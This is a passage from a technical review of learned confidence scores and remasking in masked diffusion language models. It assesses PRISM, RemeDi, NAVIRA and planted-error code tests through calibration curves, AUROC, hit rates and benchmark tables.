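- **Inserting:** to put "again" before "bounces", the model remasks the tokens "b" and "ounces", then writes "again bounces".
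- **Splitting:** an empty position remains before "Mish", the start of the name Mishka. The model remasks "Mish" and writes it as two tokens, "M" and "ish", which fills the gap.
- **Merging:** a comma and a backslash stand in two positions. The vocabulary has a single token for the pair, so the model remasks both and uses that one, which frees a position.

None of the original tokens in these cases was wrong. "Bounces" reappears one position later, and "Mishka" reads the same before and after. A low score here means that the token should not stay in its current position, which is useful for decoding but would mislead a reader looking for mistakes. Counting remasked tokens as detected errors would wrongly add two errors, for "b" and "ounces".

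The supervised labels cannot have taught this directly, since they only mark random replacements as bad. Perhaps a word in the wrong position looks enough like a random replacement, or perhaps the reinforcement stage rewarded answers in which the model had made room. The examples don't show which explanation is correct.

### PRISM on a Sudoku board

Kim and colleagues examined PRISM's learned score on Sudoku, where it is clear which tokens are correct. They trained a masked diffusion model with 28.6 million parameters on 48,000 puzzles and added a small output head for the score. On the board they publish, the three wrong digits score low and the other cells score close to 0.99. They conclude that the model has learned the score almost perfectly.

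This is better evidence than RemeDi's shaded words because it compares the score with the correct answers, but it covers only one board. Kim and colleagues set aside 2,000 puzzles for evaluation and report how many the model solves, not how well the score separates wrong cells from right ones. With 81 cells per board, those puzzles could have given a very precise estimate of the score's AUROC.

Sudoku is also an easy case for PRISM. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so each cell has only one acceptable digit and a low probability does mean an error. The three mistakes on this board lie in different rows, columns and boxes. If the board is full, each wrong digit appears again in its row, its column and its box, whereas the correct digits it clashes with break fewer rules. A short program that counted repeats would find all three mistakes. The result suggests that PRISM's training works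 as intended, but ordinary prose has few rules this strict.

### PRISM's calibration curve

For ordinary text, Kim and colleagues used their model with 170 million parameters, which they trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They made the calibration curve as follows:

1. The model writes texts of 1,024 tokens in 256 steps, without remasking anything.
2. At each step, the program records PRISM's score for every visible token.
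3. For each of these tokens, the program masks that token alone, runs the network again and records the probability that the network gives to the token it has just removed.
4. The program sorts the tokens into bins by score. For each bin, it plots the average probability from step 3 against the average score.

If the tokens in a bin have an average score of 0.30 and an average probability of 0.30, the bin lies on the diagonal. Kim and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each of several steps and found that the curves stay close to the diagonal, which they call surprising. Yuan and colleagues recommend plotting separate curves for diffusion models in general, because a score can be too high early in generation and too low near the end, and a single curve would not show this.

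The curve compares PRISM's learned score with the same model's ordinary token probability after masking. The caption describes the vertical axis as the probability that a token "matches the ground truth", estimated with the model, but the model generated these texts from scratch, so there is no original token to match. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.40 where real writers would use it 1% of the time, a score of 0.40 lies exactly on the diagonal. A high score for a token in a false statement can also lie on the diagonal if the model finds that statement likely.

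The agreement between PRISM's score and the masked probability is still some evidence that both are accurate, because PRISM trains the score on labels from real text rather than training it to match the masked probability. But they could also agree because both are wrong in the same way, which is quite possible since they share almost the whole network.

PRISM also saves compute. The program writes four tokens per step, so checking each visible token at every step by masking it would take about 130,000 passes through the network for a single text. PRISM gets its scores from the 256 passes that generation already needs. If the aim is only to get the model's own estimate of how likely each token is, with little compute, the curve is good evidence that PRISM succeeds.

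The curve is a limited test of agreement because it shows only the average in each bin. A bin at 0.30 could contain tokens that all have a masked probability near 0.30, or equal numbers of tokens at 0 and at 0.60. The bin would lie on the diagonal in both cases, but in the second the score would fail to separate the two groups of tokens. A scatter plot or a correlation would distinguish these cases.

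### Training with many tokens filled at once

In theory, filling several positions together when making PRISM's training examples changes what the score estimates, so the score should differ from the probability with one token masked. Kim and colleagues trained this model by filling 32 positions at a time, yet the curve shows its score staying close to that probability. On web text, the change in the target seems to be small, at least on average.

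However, Kim and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and found that smaller groups led to better text. They blamed the large groups for a "poorly calibrated quality estimator".

That explanation may be right, but they did not test it by measuring calibration. They measured MAUVE, which compares a large sample of generated text with human text and gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more alike. The calibration curve that looks so good comes from a model with groups of 32, the size that did worst in this comparison. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two models differed in other ways. For the comparison, the program chose positions at random and excluded unlikely words, while for the main model it chose positions by confidence and allowed any word. Either those differences matter a lot, or the harm from large groups does not show up in this curve.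 Calibration curves for all four group sizes would have helped.

### Positions with many good answers

Kim and colleagues plotted visible tokens by PRISM score and entropy to check how often low scores fall on positions with many plausible words (high entropy). Tokens with low scores and high entropy appeared at every stage of generation. Many low scores on web text therefore probably belong to words that are not errors.

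Fomenko and colleagues observed that when a program always remasks the lowest-scoring tokens, it tends to choose the same positions again and again. This is consistent with low scores marking positions that have many good options. Replacing a bad word should usually raise the score, but if a position has twenty good options, the replacement scores as low as the original, and the program remasks it at the next step.

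To correct for this, Kim and colleagues use

$$s=p(\text{token})\cdot e^{H},\qquad H=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{1}{p(v)},$$

where p is the probability given the rest of the text, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and H is the entropy. The factor e^H can be read as the effective number of options. Say that "Six apples went into the" can continue with "pies" at 0.5, "oven" at 0.3 or "bowl" at 0.2. The entropy is 1.03 and the factor is 2.8, so "bowl" goes up from 0.2 to 0.56. A value of 1 means that the token is about as likely as a typical word drawn from the distribution.

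Since the correction needs the whole distribution, Kim and colleagues applied it to a variant without a separate score. It extends the training of the ordinary token output to visible positions, so strictly speaking its numbers are token probabilities. They then let each version choose which tokens to remask and measured MAUVE for different numbers of generation steps:

| Number used for remasking | Training steps | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
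|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM's learned score | 10,000 | 0.132 | 0.278 | 0.419 | 0.434 | 0.510 |
| Token probability | 20,000 | 0.144 | 0.249 | 0.359 | 0.435 | 0.421 |
| Token probability with entropy | 20,000 | 0.195 | 0.322 | 0.433 | 0.442 | 0.520 |

At 256 steps, the correction raises MAUVE from 0.359 to 0.433. The gain is similar at 128 and 1,024 steps but almost disappears at 512. The corrected version is clearly better than PRISM's ordinary score at 64 and 128 steps and only slightly better at higher step counts, but the ordinary score needed half as many training steps. Kim and colleagues give no error bars, so the small differences may be noise.

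The correction also makes the text more varied and, by one measure, less fluent. At 256 steps, perplexity rises from 13.7 to 17.5, which means the text is harder for another language model to predict. Perplexity should rise if the program stops replacing unusual words with common ones, so the result supports the idea that many of the low-scoring tokens were fine, though neither MAUVE nor perplexity measures whether any individual token was.

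The correction has a drawback that these measures would not detect. Suppose the model writes "The company was founded in 1987" with no information about the true year. Fifty years might each have a probability of 0.02. The entropy factor is then 50, so 1987 gets a corrected score of 1, as does every other year on the list, although only one can be right. PRISM's uncorrected score of 0.02 would at least have marked the date as doubtful. High entropy is a good reason to keep a word when the choice is between "used" and "baked", but for names, dates and quantities it often means that the model lacks the information to choose correctly.

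### Low scores early in generation

PRISM's scores are also low near the start of generation, when most of the text is still missing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of later context, not to bad tokens. In their web-text experiments, they allow remasking only in the second half of the steps. On Sudoku, they allow it from the beginning, presumably because the clues already provide plenty of context.

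The early scores may be well calibrated. PRISM's target is the probability of a token given the rest of the text, and when the rest is 1,023 masks, hardly any word has a probability above a few percent. A low score is then correct, but it is only weakly related to whether the word will look wrong in the finished text.

A fixed cutoff is hard to choose because a score of 0.1 may be normal at step 10 but deserves attention at step 250, when nearly every other word is in place. A program that remasks the lowest-scoring tokens at each step avoids part of this problem because it only compares scores within a step. But it still needs a rule for how many tokens to remask, and the right number may be zero in early steps.

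### Checks against the right tokens

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an ECE or AUROC that tests a learned per-token score against whether the tokens are correct. Jiang and Park measure ECE, but for ordinary token probabilities. Fomenko and colleagues reuse PRISM's score, but they evaluate the resulting text by its fluency, variety and grades from another language model.

*JUMP* (2026) trains a PRISM score and reports an AUROC, but the AUROC is for a privacy task, detecting whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data. The method uses the score to pick the tokens most useful for this. A simpler version, which picks tokens by the model's ordinary probabilities at visible positions, performs about as well. For this purpose, at least, the learned score adds little to what the model already produces.

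Accuracy, the share of tokens rightly approved or rejected, would not show how well a score ranks tokens or whether it is calibrated. Suppose that two thirds of the tokens are correct, so that approving every token gives an accuracy of 0.67. Using a score to approve every correct token and reject 55% of the wrong ones raises accuracy to 0.85. If the remaining 45% of wrong tokens all score just below the correct ones, the AUROC is 1.0, but if they all score above them, it is 0.55. Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on which side of the cutoff each score falls. With a cutoff of 0.5, a score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99.

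Both would not be difficult to measure, because PRISM's training already produces pairs of a score and a label that records whether the token matched the original. One could compute ECE and AUROC by running the same procedure on texts the model has not seen and saving the pairs. The label counts "baked" as an error whenever the original was "used", so the results would have the same flaw. They would also come from real text with a few of the model's words in it, whereas during generation the model reads mostly its own words.

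## Tests with wrong tokens planted in the text

Counting the errors a confidence score catches requires knowing where the errors are, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. An experimenter replaces a few tokens in a correct program or solved puzzle with wrong ones, runs the model once on the result, and checks whether the wrong tokens get the lowest scores.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, built such a test from four collections of short Python tasks. They changed one to five tokens in a reference solution, swapping an operator for another operator, a name for another name from the same function, or a number for another number. In a function that checks whether n is prime, `n % k == 0` might become `n % k != 0`, or `n < 2` might become `n < 0`. Some swaps don't break the program, so they ran each altered program and kept it only if it failed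 the task's tests. This left about 3,200 programs with one planted error, averaging 56 tokens each.

The model receives the whole program with no masks. The score at each position is the ordinary token probability the model assigns to the token already there. Standard training does not supervise predictions at these visible positions.

Zhang and colleagues use three measures. The confidence gap is the average probability of the correct tokens minus that of the planted errors. The top-K hit rate is the share of programs in which at least one planted error is among the K positions with the lowest probability. The top-5 false positive rate is the share of the five lowest-probability positions that hold correct tokens. With a single planted error, this rate can't go below 0.8, because at least four of the five tokens must be correct.

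### A large gap with poor localization

These are the results for three standard models with one planted error. Open-dCoder is a small model for code.

| Model | Gap | Top-1 hit rate | Top-5 hit rate | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B-Base | 0.578 | 0.094 | 0.590 | 0.776 |
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 0.235 | 0.178 | 0.770 | 0.552 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.106 | 0.147 | 0.509 | 0.143 |

All three do better than picking a token at random, which would find the error a few percent of the time. But Dream has by far the largest gap and the lowest top-1 hit rate.

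A model can have a large gap between the average probability it gives correct tokens and the probability it gives an error, yet still score some correct tokens below the error. Suppose a made-up program has 50 tokens, one of them wrong. One model gives the error a probability of 0.30, three correct tokens 0.10 and the other 46 correct tokens 0.95. The correct tokens average 0.90, so the gap is 0.60, but the error has only the fourth-lowest score. A second model gives the error 0.85 and every correct token 0.95. Its gap is just 0.10, but the error has the lowest score. The first model's three low scores reduce the average for correct tokens only from 0.95 to 0.90, but they place three correct tokens below the error.

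AUROC can hide the same problem. The first model in the example has an AUROC of 0.94. On HumanEval, one of the four collections, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.921 for Dream and 0.840 for Open-dCoder, yet Open-dCoder had the better top-1 hit rate (0.242 against 0.101, averaged over one to five errors). In a program of 60 tokens with one error, an AUROC of 0.92 means that, on average, about five correct tokens score lower than the wrong one. The hit rate is therefore the more useful measure for anyone who plans to check only the most doubtful token.

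Some of the tokens with the lowest probability are unusual but harmless. In HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, every function body starts with a blank line. Across nine models, the first token of the body had the lowest probability in 62% of these programs, although it was never the planted error. The top-1 hit rate was 0.176 on HumanEval+ and 0.359 on HumanEval, where the blank line is rare.

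Open-dCoder's top-1 hit rate rises from 0.147 with one planted error to 0.325 with four, as expected, since more errors should make a hit easier. LLaDA's falls from 0.178 to 0.159, and Dream's stays at about 0.09. Perhaps these two models keep giving the same few correct tokens the lowest confidence, in which case extra errors wouldn't raise the hit rate.

The last column of the table shows how many programs pass their tests after one round of repair, in which the decoding program remasks every token with a probability of 0.9 or less and the model fills the gaps. Dream repairs the most. Remasking by threshold does not depend on the order of the scores, so in the made-up example it would remask the error along with three correct tokens, which a capable model can often write again. This is presumably how Dream can locate errors so badly and still fix them. After four rounds, however, Dream's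 share of working programs falls to 0.732, because the model also overwrites correct tokens.

The difference between the reference solutions and the models' own code is probably not the main reason the models miss errors. When Zhang and colleagues planted single errors in each model's own correct HumanEval solutions, no model repaired more than 58% of them.

### Training on masks and wrong words together

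Zhang and colleagues then trained models to notice wrong tokens. Their training program masks a random share of a text, as usual, and replaces each remaining token with a random other word with probability 0.1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log\frac{1}{p(x_i\mid z)}+0.1\cdot\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}\log\frac{1}{p(x_i\mid z)}$$

where z is the damaged text, M the masked positions, N the replaced ones and x_i the original token. (The exact weighting of the first term varies between their models.) At a replaced position the network learns to predict the original word, which lowers the wrong word's probability. Unlike RemeDi, which also trains on random words, the model gains no separate output. The score is still a token probability, which training has made sensitive to errors.

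They applied this to LLaDA-8B-Base for 2,000 steps and compared it with the same amount of training on masks alone:

| Training | Gap | Top-1 hit rate | Repaired, one round | Repaired, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.165 | 0.551 | 0.595 |
| Masks only | 0.402 | 0.152 | 0.600 | 0.609 |
| Masks and wrong words | 0.777 | 0.608 | 0.725 | 0.623 |

The first two columns cover only HumanEval, so the untrained model's numbers differ from those above. Over all four collections, the top-1 hit rates are 0.173, 0.393 and 0.691, so training on masks alone also helps, but much less. Most of the drop from 0.725 to 0.623 comes from a formatting problem. In later rounds, the model fills the blank first line of many HumanEval+ programs with a marker that opens a code block, and the scoring rule then counts the program as empty. A more lenient rule gives 0.707.

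After this training, the network gave planted errors on HumanEval an average probability of 0.192 and correct tokens 0.969. At the error positions, the most probable token still averaged 0.866, so the network often gave high probability to a different token from the one in the text. Scoring each position by its highest token probability, as P2-Self does, doesn't detect this mismatch and gives a top-1 hit rate of only 0.153.

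The loss covers a visible position only when the token there is wrong, so it never penalizes the network for giving a correct token a low probability. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this odd feature. A perfectly trained network would give every visible token a probability of zero. The real network is nowhere near this, probably because training was short and the model already tended to give visible tokens high probabilities. Even so, the loss provides no target against which the score could be calibrated.

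In theory, adding a loss on correct visible tokens would fix this. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on Open-dCoder, repair got worse with more rounds, falling from 0.204 after one round to 0.182 after four. Without the extra loss, results improved from 0.197 to 0.205. The extra loss made the model more confident everywhere, so no token fell below the 0.9 threshold in 53% of programs, compared with 44% without it. The effect is small and rests on one training run for each version. A higher threshold might also remove it, since the problem seems to be that the scores are too high overall.

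They also varied the share of replaced words from 4% to 90%, again with Open-dCoder, and tested on HumanEval with one to five errors:

| Share replaced | Gap | Top-5 hit rate | Top-5 false positive rate | Repaired, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.807 | 0.710 | 0.240 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 0.863 | 0.663 | 0.324 |
| 70% | 0.481 | 0.913 | 0.617 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.572 | 0.874 | 0.635 | 0.163 |

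The false positive rate here can't fall below 0.4, because it covers the five most doubtful tokens and the programs contain three errors on average. Even in the best row, fewer than two of those five tokens are errors. The gap keeps growing down the table, but localization and repair get worse at the end, which is another reason not to judge a score by its gap.

Better error detection did not make LLaDA better at writing new programs. The original model solved 28% of the HumanEval+ tasks from scratch, and each of the two trained versions solved 7%.

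### The digit puzzle

Zhang and colleagues also trained two small models on Sudoku from scratch, one with masks only and one with masks and wrong digits. They then replaced 10% of the digits on solved boards with wrong ones. In the model trained on masks only, correct digits had on average 8.2 times the probability of wrong ones. In the model trained on both, the ratio was over 10,000, and it was still above 160 with 30% of the digits replaced.

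These ratios show that the second model is much surer about the errors, but not how many more of them it finds. If correct digits average 0.98, a ratio of 8.2 means wrong digits average about 0.12, and a ratio of 10,000 means they average about 0.0001. If all digits scored close to these averages, a cutoff of 0.5 would separate right from wrong perfectly in both models.

The model trained with wrong digits restored more boards in every setting Zhang and colleagues tried, with 10% or 20% of the digits replaced and up to three rounds of repair. However, it could change only 40% to 60% of the cells, and these always included every wrong one, so it had some help in finding the errors, as they acknowledge.

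### More plausible wrong tokens

Training replaces words at random, and the test does the same within each kind of token, so the model may have learned to spot random replacements rather than errors in general. To find out, Zhang and colleagues built a second set of programs with more plausible mistakes. They masked a position, took the five words that Open-dCoder ranked highest there, and planted the highest-ranked wrong word of the same kind as the original. For example, `balance = 0` became `balance = 1`. On HumanEval, the planted operators were about 975 times as likely as random ones under the model.

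| Open-dCoder version | Top-1 hit rate, random errors | Top-1 hit rate, plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.148 | 0.093 |
| Trained on masks only | 0.147 | 0.092 |
| Trained on masks and wrong words | 0.222 | 0.129 |

Plausible errors are harder than random ones for every version to detect. The advantage of the special training over masks alone shrinks from 0.075 to 0.036, so about half of it depended on the errors being random. When the error only has to be among the six lowest-scoring tokens, 85% of the advantage remains. Detection drops most for operators, where swapping `<` for `>` can produce ordinary code that only the task description shows to be wrong.

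Even these errors are easier to detect than a model's own. The planted operators typically had a probability of about 1% when the position was masked. When a model always writes its top choice, its mistakes are tokens it ranked first, often with a probability above 90%.

### A learned score on the same programs

In their one test of a learned score, Zhang and colleagues trained PRISM's score on Open-dCoder, using the published code, and applied it to the programs with one random error. Its top-1 hit rate was 0.111 and its gap was 0.087. The untrained model's token probabilities did better (0.147 and 0.106), and token probabilities after training with wrong words did better still (0.228 and 0.169).

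The result shows that a score trained on one kind of error may be poor at finding another, not that PRISM's score doesn't work. PRISM's training examples still contain masks, and they label only the model's own top choices, which almost never include a randomly planted operator. Zhang and colleagues say much the same, and describe the result as a matter of fit between method and task. The two training runs also differed by a factor of about ten in their learning rates summed over the run.

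RemeDi's learned score might do well here, since it trains on random replacements, but it does not appear in the comparison.

### Errors the model makes itself

*BackPlay* (2026) points out that the random errors in RemeDi's training don't resemble the structured mistakes a model makes itself. *RIV* (2025), which concerns models that read images as well as text, warns that errors inserted by hand may include so many trivial mistakes that they obscure the valuable logical ones.

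Testing a model on its own errors is difficult because nobody has marked where they are. Zhang and colleagues collected 940 programs written by Open-dCoder that failed their tests. None of the three versions of the model repaired more than one of them. The typical program was 59 token edits away from the reference solution, so there was no single wrong token to find. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat the result as uninformative about confidence.

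Other researchers have used self-made errors for training and measured whether the answers improve. Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, mask part of a text, let the model fill it in with its top choices, and then train the same model to recover the original from the filled-in version. During generation, extra correction steps let the model overwrite words it has already written. They trained LLaDA-8B-Base this way and compared it with a version trained on masks and random words, using the same data:

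| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and random words | 64.02 | 56.88 | 89.01 | 48.52 |
| Own errors, no correction steps | 69.51 | 57.41 | 91.36 | 51.98 |
| Own errors, with correction steps | 72.56 | 69.31 | 92.19 | 55.06 |

The numbers are percentages of tasks solved, the first two in code and the others in math. Training on masks alone gave 58.54 on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the rise from 64.02 to 69.51 is nine more solved tasks, but scores rose on all four benchmarks.

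Training on the model's own errors requires two passes through the network per step, so Schiff and colleagues also trained a masks-only version for twice as long. It still did worse on all four. They do not report the same check for random words. Their results favor self-made errors as training material but are not direct evidence about confidence, because the method has no separate score and Schiff and colleagues don't count how many wrong tokens the model detects. Part of the gain appears even without correction steps, so it can't all come from catching errors.

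Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, made a similar change to LLaDA2.1-mini, a model that learned to edit visible tokens from random replacements. After the model was briefly trained further on its own drafts, its accuracy on CMATH, a set of Chinese elementary-school math problems, rose from 82.33% to 87.80%, and its edits fell from 4.26 to 1.73 per 100 tokens. Gains on two other benchmarks were under two points, and the score on 30 competition problems stayed at nine. The combination of fewer edits and better answers suggests that many of the old edits were useless or harmful. But Yao compares the new model only with the released one, not with one given the same extra training on random errors, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. The math answers also became about 55% longer.

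Puzzles allow a more direct test because each cell has a known right answer, even when the mistake is the model's own. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) compares token probability with a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the network's internal activity to predict whether a cell will be wrong. When the model first fills a cell, the probe has an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.732 for token probability. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because only the probe was trained on examples of right and wrong cells. Still, it shows that the network contains information about its own errors that its token probabilities leave out, and a learned score could in principle use that information.

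The model can find such an error and still be unable to fix it. When the program masked one wrong cell, kept the rest and let the model try again, the model rarely wrote the right value. The remaining cells may include other mistakes that fit the first one, like the two matching 74s in the multiplication example.

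## Letting the score decide which tokens to rewrite

If a confidence score can find bad tokens, remasking the lowest-scoring ones should improve a text more than remasking the same number at random. How much more depends on what the model writes in the gaps. Suppose a program remasks K tokens, and a share q of them is wrong. The model corrects a wrong token with probability r and spoils a right one with probability d. On average, the number of wrong tokens then falls by

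$$K\,\bigl[\,q\,r-(1-q)\,d\,\bigr].$$

In an invented example, 2% of a text's tokens are wrong and the model rewrites 50 tokens (K). Each rewrite has a 0.4 chance of fixing a wrong token (r) and a 0.002 chance of spoiling a correct one (d). If the tokens are chosen at random, 2% of those chosen are wrong (q), and rewriting them removes a net 0.3 errors on average. A score that raises q to 10% removes 1.9. But if the model never finds the right replacement, r is 0 and even a perfect score removes no errors.

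A benchmark result reflects the combined effect of the model, the number of remasked tokens, the amount of computation and how the program picks the tokens. The fairest test of a score therefore changes only how the program picks the tokens and keeps the rest the same.

### PRISM against random remasking

Kim and colleagues came close to this test with PRISM's learned score on LLaDA-8B. Their random baseline is ReMDM, the basic method of Wang and colleagues, which ignores how good a token looks. All the remasking methods use the same fine-tuned weights and the same number of steps, and remask a fixed number of tokens per block. The results are percentages of Python tasks solved:

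| Tokens to remask | HumanEval, 256 steps | 512 | 1,024 | MBPP, 256 steps | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest PRISM score | 28.0 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 21.8 | 29.1 | 32.3 |
| Random (ReMDM) | 26.2 | 34.8 | 42.5 | 19.7 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| By stored token probability (ReMDM-conf) | 25.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 32.5 |
| None | 25.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 27.8 | 31.9 |

At 256 steps, PRISM scores about two points higher than random choice on both HumanEval and MBPP. At 1,024 steps, the two are practically equal on HumanEval, and random choice is slightly ahead on MBPP.

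HumanEval has 164 tasks, so PRISM's lead is three tasks at 256 steps, seven at 512 and at most one at 1,024. The 42.5% figure doesn't match a whole number of tasks, so it may be an average over several runs or a misprint. Kim and colleagues give only the totals, not which tasks each method solved, so the lead of seven is hard to judge. It would be convincing if PRISM solved seven tasks that random choice missed and missed none that random choice solved. But if those counts were 17 and 10, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

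They also tried several remasking counts for each method, two at 256 steps and five at the higher step counts, and reported the best result. This is a fair comparison among the remasking methods, but the version without remasking has no such count to tune, so its deficit is probably somewhat exaggerated.

Kim and colleagues argue that PRISM helps most when there are few steps, because filling many positions at once causes more clashes that the score can detect. The MBPP results fit this explanation, as PRISM's lead over no remasking shrinks from 3.6 points at 256 steps to 0.4 at 1,024. On HumanEval, however, the lead grows from 2.4 to 6.1 points. Random remasking gains 5.9 points on HumanEval at 1,024 steps, so nearly all of PRISM's improvement at that setting comes from rewriting tokens, regardless of which ones are chosen.

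Random choice may catch up because the program could remask more tokens per block, up to 16 at 1,024 steps compared with 6 at 256. In a block of 32 tokens, for example, 16 random picks would include many of the bad ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the limit was also 16 at 512 steps, where PRISM had its largest lead.

PRISM's advantage is much larger on web text. With the 170-million-parameter model, PRISM has a MAUVE of 0.419 at 256 steps and 0.510 at 1,024, compared with 0.216 and 0.403 for random remasking. But Kim and colleagues took the random remasking results from Wang and colleagues' paper, so the comparison reflects differences in how the model was trained as well as in how tokens were chosen for remasking.

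### What PRISM repaired and what it spoiled

Without remasking, 26 of LLaDA's HumanEval programs had syntax errors, and PRISM corrected 19 of them. In one, LLaDA wrote `elif:` without a condition, and the PRISM version has `else:`. PRISM also fixed a logical error in a program that was supposed to put a separator between numbers but also added one after the last number.

Kim and colleagues don't count the syntax errors that PRISM introduced or those that random remasking would have repaired. A program with valid syntax can also still be incorrect. In the table above, PRISM solves at most ten more tasks than the version without remasking. If the 19 repairs come from one of those runs, some of the repaired programs still failed or PRISM broke programs that would have worked without remasking.

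PRISM broke at least one program that LLaDA had written correctly. The task was to list numbers in the order smallest, largest, next smallest and so on. LLaDA's program sorts the list and takes numbers from both ends. PRISM's version repeatedly removes the minimum and then the maximum, so when the list has an odd number of elements, it eventually tries to take the maximum of an empty list and crashes. Kim and colleagues call this overcorrection. In the program for reading musical notes, by contrast, PRISM left the faulty reasoning unchanged.

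Using the PRISM-trained model to score text from an ordinary LLaDA-8B raised HumanEval from 23.2% to 34.1%, or 18 more tasks. In theory this should work, because PRISM's target depends on the real text and not on which network wrote the token. Still, the gain is surprisingly large, bigger than any PRISM achieved on its own model's text, and there is no random baseline to compare it with. Running a second network also adds computation at every step.

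### RemeDi's headline results

After both training stages, RemeDi solves 89.1% of GSM8K (grade-school math), 52.9% of MATH, 73.2% of HumanEval and 59.4% of MBPP. Huang and colleagues list the original LLaDA at 78.3%, 38.9%, 45.7% and 39.0%.

These differences reflect much more than the learned score. Huang and colleagues trained RemeDi on about 18.8 million public examples and another 140,000 of their own, most of which GPT-4.1 generated. The reinforcement stage used problems from GSM8K and MATH, presumably from their training sets. RemeDi could also write up to 1,024 tokens on GSM8K and 2,048 on MATH, while LLaDA was limited to 256 on both.

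A controlled comparison in the same paper gives a more modest picture. Huang and colleagues started from a version of LLaDA that could already write answers of variable length. They trained it for 3,000 steps in two ways, with the same data and settings:

| Further training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 34.7 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 | 43.4 |
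| RemeDi's supervised stage | 83.6 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 44.0 |

RemeDi's training does better on all four benchmarks than ordinary fine-tuning, which still provides most of the improvement. With RemeDi's training, the model solves about 7 more problems on GSM8K, 13 on MATH-500 and 3 on each of the code benchmarks, or 26 out of nearly 2,500.

Even this lead may not come from remasking. RemeDi has extra network layers, and its training texts contain random wrong words. Schiff and colleagues found that training on such words improved HumanEval results without any learned score. RemeDi also uses its score to decide which masks to fill first, so it could gain from filling them in a better order without correcting any errors.

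Without any new training, these effects could be separated by running one trained RemeDi model with remasking switched off, then with the same number of remasked tokens chosen at random, and then with the lowest-probability tokens remasked. Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison for RemeDi, and no later paper appears to either. Their ReMDM baseline uses the original LLaDA, where random remasking raises GSM8K from 78.3 to 81.4 and slightly lowers the other three results.

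The RemeDi paper compares its method for the reinforcement stage with LLaDOU, an earlier method from the same group that doesn't use remasking. After 50 training steps, accuracy on GSM8K was 80.00% with remasking and 77.58% without. After 200 steps, the gap had shrunk to about one point (83.33% against 82.35%), so remasking may mainly speed up training.

### The trouble with always picking the lowest score

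PRISM's program always remasks the lowest-scoring tokens. Fomenko and colleagues criticize this rule because it remasks valid but rare words and returns to the same positions. They also object that PRISM computes its scores and predictions in the same pass through the network. Suppose the program remasks "left" in the apple sentence and fills the last blank in the same step. The network predicts the last word with "left" still in its input, so the bad token influences the text once more before the program removes it.

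NAVIRA uses two passes. The first scores the tokens, the program masks the ones it has picked, and the second fills the blanks without seeing the original tokens. NAVIRA also randomly draws the tokens to remask, with weights exp(−s/τ), where s is PRISM's raw score. A low temperature τ strongly favors the lowest scores. In the best versions, τ rises during generation, which makes the draw more even.

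Fomenko and colleagues tested this on the small web-text model, giving every method the same number of passes. Entropy here measures the variety of tokens in the generated text.

| Remasking rule | Perplexity, 256 passes | Entropy | Perplexity, 1,024 passes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.17 | 5.65 | 67.01 | 5.62 |
| Lowest scores, one pass per step (PRISM) | 15.85 | 5.17 | 7.59 | 4.75 |
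| Lowest scores, two passes per step | 6.42 | 4.49 | 1.94 | 2.91 |
| Random draw by score, two passes (NAVIRA) | 12.94 | 4.96 | 2.69 | 3.30 |

The perplexity of 1.94 is a sign of repetition, even though low perplexity normally suggests fluent text. Assuming natural logarithms, an entropy of 5.62 corresponds to about 276 equally common tokens, and an entropy of 2.91 to about 18. Ranking the texts by perplexity alone would put the most repetitive one first.

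A large language model also graded the texts from 1 to 10. At 1,024 passes, PRISM's rule got 3.13, the two-pass rule with lowest scores got 2.77, and NAVIRA, with a slightly different temperature schedule, got 3.66. All three use the same learned score, so the differences come from how the program uses it. All the grades are low, as expected for a model this small.

In the same experiments, Fomenko and colleagues replaced PRISM's learned score with two uncertainty measures computed from the model's token probabilities, the entropy of its prediction and the margin between its top two tokens. With either measure, the text lost variety faster than with PRISM's score as the number of passes grew. This favors the learned score, at least when the program always selects the most doubtful tokens to rewrite.

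Their random baseline, ReMDM, is harder to trust. Its entropy is 1.10 at 256 passes, the same as for about three equally common tokens, while Kim and colleagues list 5.34 for ReMDM at 256 steps with a model of the same size. Unsuitable settings seem the most likely explanation for the low entropy.

### Replacing a token or masking it

Some models overwrite a doubtful token directly instead of masking it first. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced this kind of editing in a model from Ant Group. The model replaces a visible token when its network gives a different token a probability above a threshold, which is 0.5 in the recommended settings. This score is token probability rather than a learned confidence score, though LLaDA2.1 is trained on visible positions as well as masked ones.

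*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) shows how the rule can leave an obvious error in place. In "He felt very purple", the model gives "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but "purple" stays because no replacement reaches 0.5 ("sad" has 0.12 and "happy" 0.11). The rule can also change a token too early. On a question whose answer was 857, the program changed the 8 to a 6 while the other digits were still masked, and the final answer was 657. When the program instead masked the 8 and waited for the other digits, the model wrote 8 again with a probability of 0.94.

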